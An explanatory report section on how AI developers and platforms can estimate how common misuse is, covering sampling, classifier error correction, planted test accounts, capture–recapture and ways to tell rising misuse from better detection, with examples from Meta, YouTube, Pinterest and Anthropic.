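The developer can also sample more heavily where misuse is likely. Pinterest does this to measure how often its users see content that breaks its rules, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. Pinterest is more likely to sample posts that many people see or that its safety models score as risky. To correct for this, it weights each post by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a post ten times as likely to be picked counts a tenth as much. With the same number of labels, using the risk scores raised the share of violating posts in the sample sixfold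 to 11-fold.

Targeting review at high-scoring conversations can still leave the total number of cases uncertain. In an invented example, a service has 10 million conversations in a month, and its detector gives 100,000 of them a high risk score. Reviewers read 5,000 high-scoring conversations and 5,000 of the rest. They find 50 cases in the high-scoring sample, or 1%, so the whole high-scoring group should contain about 1,000. They find none in the other sample, but by the rule of three the prevalence there could still be as high as 0.06%, or about 5,900 cases in 9.9 million conversations. The total could therefore be anywhere from about 1,000 to about 7,000, and almost all of that uncertainty comes from conversations without a high score.

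For this reason, a targeted audit must still devote much of its review effort to low-scoring conversations. Pinterest gives every post some chance of selection, however low its score. Dobi and colleagues also found in a simulation that moderate weighting by risk score narrowed the margin of error by about 46%. With very heavy weighting, the margin was 2.9 times as wide as with moderate weighting.

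Audits most often fail because reviewers don't recognise what they are reading. If they spot only half of the misuse they read, the limit rises from 3 to 6 in 10,000. A single request from a distillation campaign looks like ordinary work, so a sample of separate conversations would miss nearly all misuse of this kind. To catch it, the developer should sample accounts instead and have reviewers read several weeks of each account's history.

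The sample also has to come from the population in question. Anthropic's scan of its contractors' chats found no clearly concerning misuse, but this is weak evidence about misuse by customers, because contractors are not a random sample of Claude's users.

### How YouTube and Meta measure prevalence

Social media companies have run audits of this kind for years, though few publish the results. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) lists only Facebook, YouTube and Snap as publishing prevalence figures.

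Meta and YouTube both sample views instead of posts or videos. A post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one view. Facebook (2019) compared this to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. Facebook's estimate includes harmful content that people saw before the company removed it, content that its reviewers wrongly left up, and content that nobody detected or reported.

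YouTube calls its measure the violative view rate. Google commissioned Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, to review the method. Barnett (2021), in *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology*, explains that a classifier sorts videos into four levels of risk, with a fifth group for videos not yet scored. Trained staff then judge a random sample of views from each group. YouTube adjusts the sample sizes daily, based on each group's violation rate over the previous 90 days.

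Barnett tested the design on an invented population in which 0.2% of views broke the rules. The sample was 4,000 views a day, as at YouTube. The lowest-risk group made up 80% of views and received just over half of the sample, while the highest-risk group made up 1% of views and received 6.4% of the sample. One day's estimate had a standard deviation of 0.054 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 6,800 views to be equally precise.

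Even so, a single day's estimate could easily be wrong by half. YouTube gets its published margin of about 0.01 percentage points by averaging over a quarter, which takes roughly 360,000 human judgements. If misuse of a chatbot occurred in 1 in 10,000 conversations, one-twentieth the rate of violations in Barnett's example, the same relative precision would take about 7 million judgements a quarter.

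Meta estimates the prevalence of violations from random or stratified samples. According to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), at least two people review each item, and a third decides if they disagree. For very rare violations, Meta gives only an upper limit. At the end of 2021, it put terrorist propaganda at "at most" 0.05% of views on Facebook. A simple random sample of 6,000 views with no cases would support the same limit. Meta published no prevalence estimate for child sexual exploitation.

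The table combines Barnett's figure for YouTube with figures from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

| Platform | Kind of violation | Period | Share of views |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Any rule, except spam | January–March 2021 | 0.18% |
| Facebook | Adult nudity and sexual activity | April–June 2026 | 0.07–0.08% |
| Facebook | Violent and graphic content | April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% |
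| Instagram | Adult nudity and sexual activity | October–December 2025 | 0.09–0.11% |
| Instagram | Violent and graphic content | April–June 2026 | 0.14–0.15% |

YouTube's rate was much higher in late 2017, at 0.63% to 0.72%. NZ Herald reported that when YouTube first published the rate, it would not disclose the total number of views used to calculate it. At a rate of 0.18%, 1.8 million of every billion views are of videos that break the rules.

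The figures depend heavily on who labels the sample and which rules they apply. Instagram's nudity figure had been 0.06% to 0.07% a quarter earlier, and Meta attributes the apparent increase to better training for reviewers and changes in how they work. In March 2026, the company announced that its next reports would use AI tools to help measure prevalence. Facebook's nudity figure then fell from 0.10% to 0.11% down to 0.07% to 0.08%. Meta credits language models that closed gaps in its enforcement, but the new measurement method could also have contributed. At YouTube, a stricter policy on online gambling slightly raised the rate in 2025, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

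Outside checks have mostly covered the statistics, not the labelling. Barnett did not assess YouTube's classifier or the quality of its reviewers' decisions, and had no access to the underlying data. The accounting firm Ernst & Young found that Meta had calculated its metrics fairly, but gave no opinion on whether it had labelled the content correctly. Meta's sample also leaves out some languages and parts of its platforms, although the parts it covers account for more than 90% of views.

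The best-known criticism is about measuring views rather than users. Social Media Today reported that a complaint on behalf of 33 American states contrasted Meta's figure of 10 or 11 views of hate speech per 10,000 with an internal survey. In that survey, 17.6% of Facebook users and 19.3% of Instagram users said they had witnessed hate speech or discrimination. The states later accused Meta of suppressing a survey that conflicted with the metric it promoted (MLex's *US state AGs push back on Meta arguments* (2025)). Meta settled with them in August 2026, during a trial.

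The two figures are consistent. If 0.1% of views contain hate speech, someone who sees 200 posts has a 1 − 0.999^200, or 18%, chance of seeing it at least once. Meta's number could be accurate and still mislead readers about how many people encounter hate speech. An AI developer could mislead in the same way by publishing only the share of conversations that involve misuse, so it should also publish the share of accounts involved in misuse.

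The Record reported on a second internal survey, in which 13% of Instagram users under 16 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. A sample of content views is badly suited to measuring this harm because whether a message is unwanted depends on the recipient, and it is easier to ask recipients than to infer their view from the text.

An average across a whole platform can also hide a sharp increase for a small group. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* describes a count of abusive comments aimed at American lawmakers, in which hateful comments rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000 after Meta scaled back its automatic enforcement. Meta reported in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that prevalence had stayed largely the same in most areas after the changes it announced that January. Both could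 be right, because prevalence is a share of all views on Facebook and Instagram, and some 23,000 extra comments would barely change it. An AI developer's overall misuse rate could likewise stay flat while a handful of users began serious work on pathogens, so developers need a separate estimate for each harm category.

Conversations and accounts are better units than views for measuring chatbot misuse. Most answers have only one reader, and the harm usually happens outside the chat, for example when the user sends a phishing email or runs malware.

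OpenAI's and Anthropic's public figures covered so far, including Anthropic's estimate of its revenue from rule-breaking customers, cannot replace such an audit because they all start from cases that somebody found. To publish a figure comparable to YouTube's, a developer would have to sample unflagged conversations as well as flagged ones, and state the sample size, the margin of error and the share of traffic it could sample.

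### Correcting for classifier error

Most developers already run classifiers over far more conversations than people could read, but when misuse is rare, the share of conversations these classifiers flag is far higher than the actual prevalence.

Take 10 million conversations with a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, so that 1,000 involve misuse. The classifier has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 900 of those 1,000. Its specificity is 99.9%, meaning that it correctly passes 99.9% of innocent conversations and wrongly flags the other 0.1%, which comes to 9,999:

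precision = 900 ÷ (900 + 9,999) ≈ 8%

The classifier flags 10,899 conversations, almost 11 times the true number of cases, and about 92% of the flags are false.

If the error rates are known, a standard formula from medical testing, the Rogan–Gladen correction, recovers the prevalence:

prevalence = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Here that is (0.10899% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%) = 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, which is correct.

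The formula is weak because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. If the false positive rate is really 0.105% and the team uses 0.1%, its estimate is more than double the true prevalence. If the team uses 0.11%, the estimate is negative. The team would have to label about 1.5 million innocent conversations to measure a false positive rate of 0.1% to within 0.005 percentage points. Pinterest publishes uncorrected figures unless the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or the labelling error could be mistaken for a real change. In this example, the false positive rate is more than nine tenths of the measured prevalence.

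When misuse is very rare, it is usually better to have people check the flags. If they review a random 1,000 of the 10,899 flags and confirm 83, about 900 of the 10,899 are genuine. Dividing 900 by the sensitivity of 90% gives a total of about 1,000 cases. The review corrects for false positives, so no one needs to know their rate in advance.

The calculation still depends on the sensitivity, which is hard to measure. Teams often test a classifier on past cases, but those are only the cases somebody found, often with an earlier version of the same classifier. If the real sensitivity is 45%, there are 2,000 cases instead of 1,000, and the team couldn't detect the mistake from the flags. Dobi and colleagues recommend estimating error rates on items drawn from the same random sample as the main measurement, because a test set assembled for convenience can give the wrong rates. At a rate of 1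 in 10,000, however, a random sample contains too few real cases to estimate sensitivity.

### Planted test accounts

A developer can create known cases of misuse by having a small team open accounts and follow a script to behave like fraudsters or hackers, without telling the reviewers. The share of these test accounts that the developer catches is an estimate of its detection rate, covering every stage from the log to the reviewer's decision.

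Suppose the team runs 200 fraud accounts for 30 days and the developer catches 60, a detection rate of 30%. If the developer caught 600 real fraudsters within 30 days of their first misuse, the estimated total is 2,000 (600 ÷ 0.3), of whom it missed 1,400. With only 200 test accounts, chance alone makes any total from about 1,650 to 2,500 plausible.

That result holds only for the behaviour the team imitated. Suppose 100 of the team's accounts asked openly for scam scripts and the developer caught 50 of them, while the other 100 asked only for harmless-looking translations and it caught ten. The average detection rate is still 30%, but it depends on how many accounts of each kind the team opened. If half of the 600 real fraudsters the developer caught had asked openly for scripts and half had asked only for translations, the separate estimates are 300 ÷ 0.5 = 600 and 300 ÷ 0.1 = 3,000, which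 gives a total of 3,600 instead of 2,000.

The team should report a separate detection rate for each script and never apply it to another kind of misuse. It cannot write a script for a method that nobody has discovered yet. Real actors may behave in ways that are harder to catch, or use old accounts with a long, innocent history. Test accounts can be too easy to find because, for example, they share an office network or a company credit card.

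Staff testing a detector cannot legally upload real child abuse images, and they have to stop a fake fraud before it reaches a real victim. The fraud test therefore lacks evidence that often exposes real fraudsters, such as complaints from the people they contact. The developer also has to remove the test accounts from its ban totals and make sure that nobody reports them to the police.

### Comparing two independent sources

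Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then seeing how many fish in a second catch carry marks. The same calculation, called capture–recapture or two-source estimation, can estimate the number of actors misusing AI if two channels detect them independently.

Suppose a developer's detectors find 200 actors, and tips from outside lead it to 150, of whom 30 are also among the 200. The detectors therefore found 30 of the 150 actors in the tips, or 20%. If they found 20% of all actors as well, there must be 1,000:

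estimated total = 200 × 150 ÷ 30 = 1,000

The developer knows of 320 different actors (200 + 150 − 30), so an estimated 680 remain undetected. Because the calculation depends on an overlap of only 30, a plausible range for the total is roughly 700 to 1,300.

The main danger is that the channels are not independent. If the detection team tells an outside partner which accounts to look at, the partner will send back tips about actors the developer already knew about. Suppose this raises the overlap from 30 to 60 while both lists stay the same length. The estimate falls to 200 × 150 ÷ 60 = 500, with only 210 unseen, although the number of actors has not changed. Closer cooperation will therefore make the developer's detection seem better.

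This is a practical problem, since the channels developers use are meant to help one another. Anthropic, for example, gets leads from intelligence partners and shares some of its findings with such partners. To base an estimate on these channels, a developer should record which channel found each actor first and whether the second had any hint from the first. If it did, the developer should leave the actor off the second list, because the match is not an independent discovery.

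The channels may not be independent even if nobody shares information between them. Careless actors are easier for every channel to find, which raises the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Actors that neither channel could ever have found don't affect the calculation. If the channels cover different kinds of misuse, the estimate is too high. For example, when detectors mostly find hackers and tips mostly concern romance scams, the overlap is small and the estimate is much too high. Missed matches also raise the estimate. If investigators fail to match ten of the 30 shared actors because they use different names, the estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,500.

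A developer should therefore run the calculation separately for each harm category. In categories where both channels mainly find careless actors, or where unrecorded leads pass between them, it should treat the result as a minimum.

### Cases that outsiders find first

The share of confirmed cases that a developer first learned about from outsiders is much easier to calculate, because the developer's case record includes how each case was found. If 15 of 50 confirmed cases in a quarter began with a tip from another company, a journalist, a victim or the police, the share is 30%. If the share rises from 10% to 30%, the developer has good reason to find out what its detectors missed.

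Meta publishes the reverse of this figure, the share of violations it found before users reported them. When it began reporting on hate speech, its systems had found 23.6% of the hate speech it removed; by 2021 they found over 97%. But Facebook (2021) warned that this rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". If a company finds 97 cases and users report three more, its rate is 97% whether it missed no other cases or 10,000.

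The share of misuse that users report first is more useful when it is high. Of the content Facebook acted on in the last quarter of 2021, it found 58.8% of bullying and harassment before users reported it, compared with 95.9% of hate speech. Users had therefore noticed a lot of bullying that Facebook's systems missed.

A low share is less reassuring for an AI developer than for Facebook, because outsiders rarely see what someone types into a chatbot. They may notice a scam or a break-in without knowing that the criminal used AI, or which company's AI it was. The share can also rise for a harmless reason, such as a new partner that sends good tips. Even where users do see the content, the number of user reports is not a substitute for measuring prevalence. At Pinterest, the number of confirmed reports was only weakly related to measured prevalence.

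### Where a developer cannot see

Any of these estimates can cover only the usage that the developer can observe. There are at least four common gaps.

When a developer does not keep a customer's data, reviewers have no text to audit and can't tell which of a classifier's flags were correct. The developer can still plant test accounts under the same no-retention terms to see how much misuse the classifier catches.

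A business may use a model through a cloud provider that handles the customer's identity, payments and logs. Depending on the contract, the model's developer may see the requests but not who sent them, or may see neither. One actor with accounts on two clouds could then be counted as two.

The developer receives no logs from downloaded copies of a model, so it can't use audits, classifiers or test accounts to estimate their misuse. Evidence can come only from sources outside the developer.

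When an operation splits its work among several AI models, each developer may see only a harmless-looking part. Even a perfect audit of ChatGPT would have found only one account in the February 2026 case involving Chinese law enforcement. OpenAI banned that account, but the user's status reports described an effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running locally.

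A developer should state how much of its usage an estimate covers and test how the estimate would change if misuse were more common in the rest. Suppose it can audit 80% of conversations and finds a prevalence of 0.02%. If the other 20% are similar, the overall prevalence is also 0.02%. If misuse is ten times as common there, because careful actors choose services the developer can't audit, the overall prevalence is 0.8 × 0.02% + 0.2 × 0.2%, or 0.056%. This calculation can't include downloaded models, because nobody knows how many conversations people have with them.

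## Telling rising misuse from better detection

A developer that has estimated its detection rate for two periods can work out how much of a rise in bans comes from a rise in misuse. Suppose it bans 400 accounts for hacking in one half-year and 800 in the next. Meanwhile, usage grows by 30%, a new classifier raises the detection rate from 40% to 60%, and precision falls from 90% to 80% because the classifier also catches more innocent users. The number of accounts really engaged in misuse is:

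true cases = bans × precision ÷ detection rate

First half-year: 400 × 0.9 ÷ 0.4 = 900

Second half-year: 800 × 0.8 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1,067

Bans doubled, but misuse rose by about 19%. Usage grew by 30%, so misuse per unit of usage fell by about 9% (1.185 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 0.91).

The developer could truthfully announce that bans had doubled, that misuse had risen by a fifth or that misuse had become rarer. Estimating how many people may be getting hurt requires the number of cases, while the rate of misuse is more useful for judging whether the safeguards are keeping up with growth.

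### The input that matters most

The table changes one of the second half-year's inputs at a time.

| Change to the example | True cases | Misuse per unit of usage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,067 | Down 9% |
| Detection rate of 50% instead of 60% | 1,280 | Up 9% |
| Detection rate of 70% instead of 60% | 914 | Down 22% |
| Precision of 70% instead of 80% | 933 | Down 20% |
| Precision of 90% instead of 80% | 1,200 | Up 3% |
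| Usage growth of 20% instead of 30% | 1,067 | Down 1% |
| Usage growth of 40% instead of 30% | 1,067 | Down 15% |

A ten-point error in precision distorts an estimate of misuse about as much as a ten-point error in the detection rate, but precision is much easier to measure because the developer can review the accounts it banned. The developer also knows how much its models are used, but the detection rate depends on cases it never saw.

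Suppose that in each half-year, reviewers recheck 200 bans and a test team plants 200 hacking accounts. Sampling error in precision alone would put the change in misuse per unit of usage between a 16% fall and a 1% fall. Sampling error in the detection rate would put it between a 26% fall and a 12% rise, so the developer couldn't say whether misuse had become rarer or more common. It would need about 1,000 test accounts in each half-year to be reasonably confident that a 9% fall was real.

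However, the estimated percentage rise is unaffected if both detection rates are wrong by the same factor. If the test accounts were too easy to catch and the true detection rates were 20% and 30%, the estimates would double to 1,800 and 2,133 cases, but the rise would still be 19%. To measure a trend, a developer needs to know only how much its detection has improved, which is easier to find out than the detection rate itself.

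### Anthropic's study of 832 accounts

Outsiders usually have to judge a rise without any of these estimates. For example, the share of banned hacking accounts that Guru and colleagues rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% to 56.1% between two half-years.

Their risk score runs from 0 to 100 and has three parts.

| Part | Maximum | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 points | Clear intent, technical skill, intelligence about the actor, efforts to avoid detection |
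| Vulnerability | 35 points | The model's ability to help with the request, and an interface that allows automation, such as the API or the coding agent Claude Code |
| Impact | 30 points | Actual or potential consequences, as scored by safety classifiers and investigators |

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply these three factors, so the risk is zero if any factor is zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead, so that someone who has built working malware gets a substantial score even if there is no known victim. The score therefore measures how concerning a case is, and a higher average doesn't necessarily mean more successful attacks.

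Almost all of the accounts above the threshold were only medium risk. The American telecoms company Verizon published results from an 11-month version of the same data in its annual data breach report. Fewer than 1% of the 793 actors in that version were high or critical risk, according to *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Munera, 2026).

The cutoff between low and medium also seems to fall near the middle of the scores, so a small shift in scores moves many accounts across it. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten points, an average increase of about six points would produce the entire change from 33.5% to 56.1%.

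Chance is unlikely to explain the gap of 22.6 percentage points between the two half-years. If each half-year contained 416 accounts, the gap would be about 6.5 standard errors, and even a gap of four standard errors would be very rare by chance. Anthropic has not published the number of accounts in each half, but if one had 200 and the other 632, the gap would still be more than five standard errors. The accounts may also not be independent, since one hacker can open several. If every hacker had four accounts in the sample, the gap would be only about three standard errors.

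Guru and colleagues chose these 832 accounts from a larger number of banned accounts because there was enough detail to match each one's activity to MITRE's catalogue of hacking techniques. A group that spends weeks inside a company's network leaves much more to match than someone who asks a single question about malware. If investigators spent more time on serious cases in the second half-year, the share of riskier accounts would rise even if hackers behaved as before.

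Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. If it introduced a detector for activity inside a hacked network, it would find more of the kind of account that scores highest.

**Changes in scoring.** Anthropic's safety classifiers supply some of the points, and Claude grades each actor's technical skill from their prompts and use of tools. If Anthropic retrained a classifier during the year, the same behaviour could score higher in February 2026 than in April 2025. Guru and colleagues found that leaving out technical skill hardly changed the ranking of the accounts. This is reassuring about Claude's grading, but it doesn't show whether the classifiers scored both halves of the year in the same way.

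The score can also rise because the model has improved. The same request could score higher on vulnerability when made to a more capable model. That would be a real increase in risk, but it wouldn't mean more people were attempting serious attacks. A move from chat to Claude Code could also raise the score, but this probably explains little of the rise, because actors who used only one type of interface had very similar risk profiles regardless of the type.

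Guru and colleagues concede that better detection "may have contributed to this increase". Against this explanation, they point out that hackers also began to ask for different things. Account discovery (finding out what accounts exist on a hacked system) rose by 8.9%, and automated theft of data rose by 6.2%. Building tools such as malware fell by 12%, and phishing fell by 8.6%. The techniques that became more common usually require a hacker to be inside a network already.

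This makes a real shift plausible, but a new detector for activity inside networks would change the mix in the same direction. The changes are also modest, and it isn't clear whether they are relative changes or percentage points. If they are relative, the account discovery figure could reflect a rise from 125 to 136 accounts, which chance could easily produce. The study also reports that the most common techniques and their frequency changed little, and that the typical account used 16 techniques in both halves.

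Lateral movement, in which a hacker goes from one machine to others in the same network, was the strongest marker of a high score, but it cannot explain the whole rise either. Only 54 accounts used it all year. If the two halves of the year had equal numbers of accounts, about 94 more accounts reached medium risk in the second half than in the first. Even if all 54 dated from the second half, they would explain little more than half of that increase.

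Next year's figures will be harder still to interpret. Anthropic has expanded its detectors to look for techniques associated with high scores, which should raise the share of high-scoring accounts even if hackers' behavior doesn't change.

### Did the number of actors grow?

Guru and colleagues also state that the number of actors using AI for cyber operations is growing. That may well be true, but their published data don't show it, because they include only one total for the whole year and the share of riskier accounts in each half.

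A share can rise while the number of cases stays the same. If 521 of the accounts came from the first half and 311 from the second, the published shares would mean that about 175 accounts in each half were medium risk or higher, while the total number of accounts fell by 40%.

The only public evidence on timing does not suggest growth. Adding a twelfth month to the Verizon data raised the total by 39 accounts, from 793 to 832, compared with an average of 72 a month over the first eleven. This doesn't show that hacking declined, since investigators may not yet have documented the latest cases. Even a full monthly series would count only accounts with enough detail for the study, so its totals would depend on how many cases investigators write up.

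Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary published the same day, is more careful. It leaves the claim about the number of actors out of its main conclusions and calls the evidence "consistent with" AI making attackers more dangerous. But Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* lists the growing number of actors as a key conclusion and follows it with the 33% and 56% figures, neither of which measures how many actors there are.

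### Tests a developer can run

The most useful test is to run an old version of the detector, called a frozen detector, on new logs. In the opening example, the old classifier found 360 true cases in the first half-year (400 bans at 90% precision). The developer runs it alongside the new classifier on the second half-year's logs, and reviewers confirm 427 of the accounts the old one flags. Measured this way, misuse rose by about 19% (427 ÷ 360 ≈ 1.19). This matches the earlier answer but doesn't require knowing either detection rate.

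The test assumes that the old detector still catches the same share of misuse. If hackers have learned to avoid it, it may find only 320 cases in the new logs, which would look like an 11% fall. Running the new detector on the old logs helps reveal this, but a detector trained on recent attacks may miss older methods and so exaggerate the rise. The two tests therefore often give a low and a high estimate, and a large difference between them suggests that methods have changed.

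Running a frozen detector on new traffic requires only a saved copy of the software, but running a new detector on old traffic requires the old text. If the developer has kept only flagged text, the new detector can't find what the old one missed, so the developer should run both versions side by side for a few months after each upgrade. It should also give the same reviewers a mixture of old and new cases with the dates removed, so that changes in how people review cases don't distort the comparison.

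Anthropic could similarly rescore all 832 accounts with one version of its classifiers. That would show whether changes in scoring caused the rise, but it wouldn't correct for how Anthropic found and selected the accounts.

Comparing detection channels is a relatively easy way to tell rising misuse from better detection. A new classifier shouldn't affect how often victims, journalists or other companies send tips. If cases found by the classifier triple while cases from tips stay level, better detection is the more likely explanation. If both triple, misuse has probably risen. But publicity or a new partnership can also increase tips, and there may be too few tips to show a trend. An increase from 40 to 48, for instance, could easily be chance.

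Counting severe and minor cases separately also helps. A more sensitive detector tends to add borderline cases first, while the worst cases were more likely to come to light anyway, for example because there were victims. Suppose minor cases rise from 350 to 740 and severe cases from 50 to 60. The total has doubled, but most of the increase is in minor cases, as better detection would produce. In Anthropic's study, the riskier group instead grew as a share of the total. This would be good evidence of a real change if the company had studied a random sample of its cyber bans, but it studied the well-documented ones.

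Finally, the developer should divide misuse cases by usage of the product that was misused. About 80% of the actors in Anthropic's study misused Claude Code. If use of Claude Code tripled while total use of Claude grew by half, dividing hacking cases by total use would make Claude Code's ordinary growth look like a rise in hacking.

### Comparing with outside records of hacking

Victims, insurers and the police keep records of hacking that don't depend on an AI developer's detectors. If the number of incidents in these records rises along with the developer's count of misuse, better detection by the developer is less likely to be the whole explanation.

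Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) draws on cases from police forces, forensic firms, law firms and insurers. Hackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 31% of the breaches it analysed, up from 20% a year earlier. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), links the increase to AI, which helps attackers exploit a known flaw within hours instead of months. But as Munera points out, victims had also become slower to fix flaws. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those being exploited, down from 38%, and the median time to fix one rose from 32 days to 43. Attackers could therefore have exploited more flaws without any help from AI.

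The dates also make Verizon's figures a poor check on Anthropic's. According to Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), the breaches occurred between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025. The second half of Anthropic's study began around September 2025, so it overlaps with that period by only about two months. The part of Verizon's report that deals directly with hackers' use of AI is based on accounts Anthropic banned, so citing it as confirmation would count the same evidence twice.

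Figures that count attacks by type of attacker can rise even if the number of attacks doesn't. The security company CrowdStrike reported an 89% rise in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" from 2024 to 2025. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the American think tank CSIS, cautions that most of these attacks used existing methods. The label also describes the attacker, so if a gang carries out 100 attacks every year and starts using AI in 2025, all 100 of that year's attacks may enter the count.

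In early November 2026, officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) pointed to a surge in newly discovered software flaws, but experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency warned of "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks, with incidents across several sectors (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The two statements are compatible because the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses rather than newly discovered ones.

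The NCSC's warning is good evidence of a real increase, but it gave no figures, and it depends on investigators recognising that an attacker used AI. The attack software the warning described is noisy and easy to detect, and defenders may have become better at recognising it once they knew its name.

The NCSC attributes the low cost of these attacks largely to free hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers of API access. Attacks that use a downloaded model don't add to any developer's ban count. Reselling can also hide a rise in misuse, because the developer may see one reseller's account instead of the many hackers behind it. Attacks could therefore increase sharply while every developer's count stays flat.

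Figures are available for Japan, where companies must report a leak of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering it, which keeps the reporting lag short. *Double Trouble* (2026), by the staff of the news site Nippon.com, gives fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access a month from April to June 2026 and 830 in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for September. The daily rate rose about fivefold, from ten in September to 52 in the first 16 days of October.

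Part of that rise may come from the commission's practice of counting reports from companies, since one attack on a shared supplier can produce many reports. The Jiji Press story *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) reports that an attack on the KARTE service on 13 November led to breaches at about 2,200 companies. If each had filed its own report, that attack alone would have produced more reports than the 2,094 the commission received from April to mid-October. The same story cites a private survey that found only 237 breach cases in November, so the survey can't have counted every affected company.

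Shared suppliers are unlikely to explain the whole October surge. If one attack had produced as many as 500 of the 830 reports, the other 330 would still be about 21 a day, twice September's rate. Financial and telecoms firms are also missing from the figures, so the true number of incidents was probably higher. The figures don't show how many of the attackers used AI or whose model they used, and *Double Trouble* reports only a belief that many used AI.

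These records are strong evidence that hacking increased in autumn 2026, but they don't show how much of the increase involved Claude or ChatGPT. Anthropic also expanded its enforcement in August and September, just as the attacks began to rise, so its ban total for the second half of 2026 will probably reflect both more misuse and better detection. Outsiders won't be able to separate the two unless the company publishes the results of tests like those above.

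### An index of incidents per unit of usage

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to measure AI incidents relative to usage, much as road deaths are measured per mile driven. An appendix to their report on insuring AI agents, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, combines public data into an incident index and a usage index, both set to 1 in 2023.

The incident index averages four series. One covers events in the AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile largely from news reports, and another covers lawsuits about generative AI. The other two cover OpenAI and Anthropic, and are built from each company's child-safety reports and other enforcement figures, including Anthropic's account bans. The usage index combines user numbers for ChatGPT and Gemini, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text models processed, and business spending on APIs, which gets double weight.

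By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26:

incidents per unit of usage = 3.77 ÷ 19.26 ≈ 0.196

Incidents per unit of usage therefore fell by about 80% in two years. The appendix twice calls this a decline in the "usage-to-incidents ratio", but that ratio rose about fivefold.

The fall doesn't depend on any one series. When Trout and colleagues removed each in turn, the 2025 ratio ranged from 0.11 to 0.31. When they removed two at a time, the ratio fell in 35 of 36 versions. The exception was the version without the incident database and the lawsuits, which left only the company disclosures. In that version the incident index rose to 145.8, so incidents per unit of usage rose more than sevenfold.

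That exception is the version closest to a misuse indicator, because it relies on what developers found on their own services. But the rise is not a reliable measure of growth, because most of the company data have no figure for 2023 and Anthropic reported no child-abuse material that year, which leaves no sound starting point. The 80% fall is not good evidence that misuse has become rarer either, since it depends on news reports and lawsuits.

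OpenAI's enforcement figures grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025, while daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of enforcement to messages fell by about 12%. Better detection alone could have raised the enforcement figures, in which case misuse per message fell further. However, the enforcement figures combine user complaints and moderation in the EU with child-safety reports, while the message count covers users worldwide.

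Trout and colleagues acknowledge several biases that work in different directions. Growing public interest in AI brings more incidents into the database, but they suspect that growing under-reporting outweighs this, which would make the fall look too large. Companies that invest more in detection find more violations, which would make the fall look too small. Newer models process much more text for each answer, which exaggerates the growth in usage. The index also mixes real harm with attempts that a developer blocked.

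The paper argues that its result is conservative because counting blocked attempts inflates the incident index, but this holds only if blocked attempts became a larger share of the total. If they made up half of the company figures every year, the index would grow at the same rate without them, just as a constant error in the detection rate leaves a trend unchanged. With only three yearly figures, and so many things that may have changed between them, the index supports little more than the claim that recorded incidents grew more slowly than usage.

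### When the count falls

A falling count is just as ambiguous. It can mean that people have given up trying to misuse the model (deterrence), that they have learned to avoid detection (evasion), that they have moved to another company's model, or that the developer is looking less hard. Other evidence should differ in each case.

| Reason for the fall | What the developer should see | What outsiders should see |
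|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Fewer attempts, while it catches test accounts as often as before | Fewer victims |
| Evasion | More cases that outsiders find first | As many victims as before |
| Move to another model | Fewer attempts, while it catches test accounts as often as before | As many victims as before, and perhaps more cases at other developers |
| Less monitoring | It catches fewer test accounts, scans less traffic or spends fewer hours on review | As many victims as before |

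Evasion is the most dangerous to misread, because the usual correction can hide it. Suppose bans in the opening example fall from 800 to 500 in a third half-year, precision stays at 80%, and the developer still catches 60% of its test accounts. The formula gives 500 × 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or about 667 true cases, down from 1,067. But the true number could still be 1,067 if half of the hackers have switched to a method that the test team has never imitated. If the developer catches 60% of the hackers using the old method and 15% of the others, it finds 320 + 80 = 400 true cases, which at 80% precision means the same 500 bans.

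Test accounts that copy last year's methods won't reflect a change in tactics. The developer should update some of the accounts' scripts whenever it learns of a new method and keep others unchanged for comparison.

Deterrence and a move to another model look the same in the developer's logs, because in both cases the requests stop. Known cases suggest that determined actors often move. Zhipu's employees did so when Fable's safeguards hindered them, and the NCSC found hackers relying on cheap open models. A move reduces the harm that this developer's model enables, so the developer can legitimately count it as an improvement in its own indicator. A regulator who wants fewer victims should give that improvement less weight, because the same actors may still cause harm with another model.

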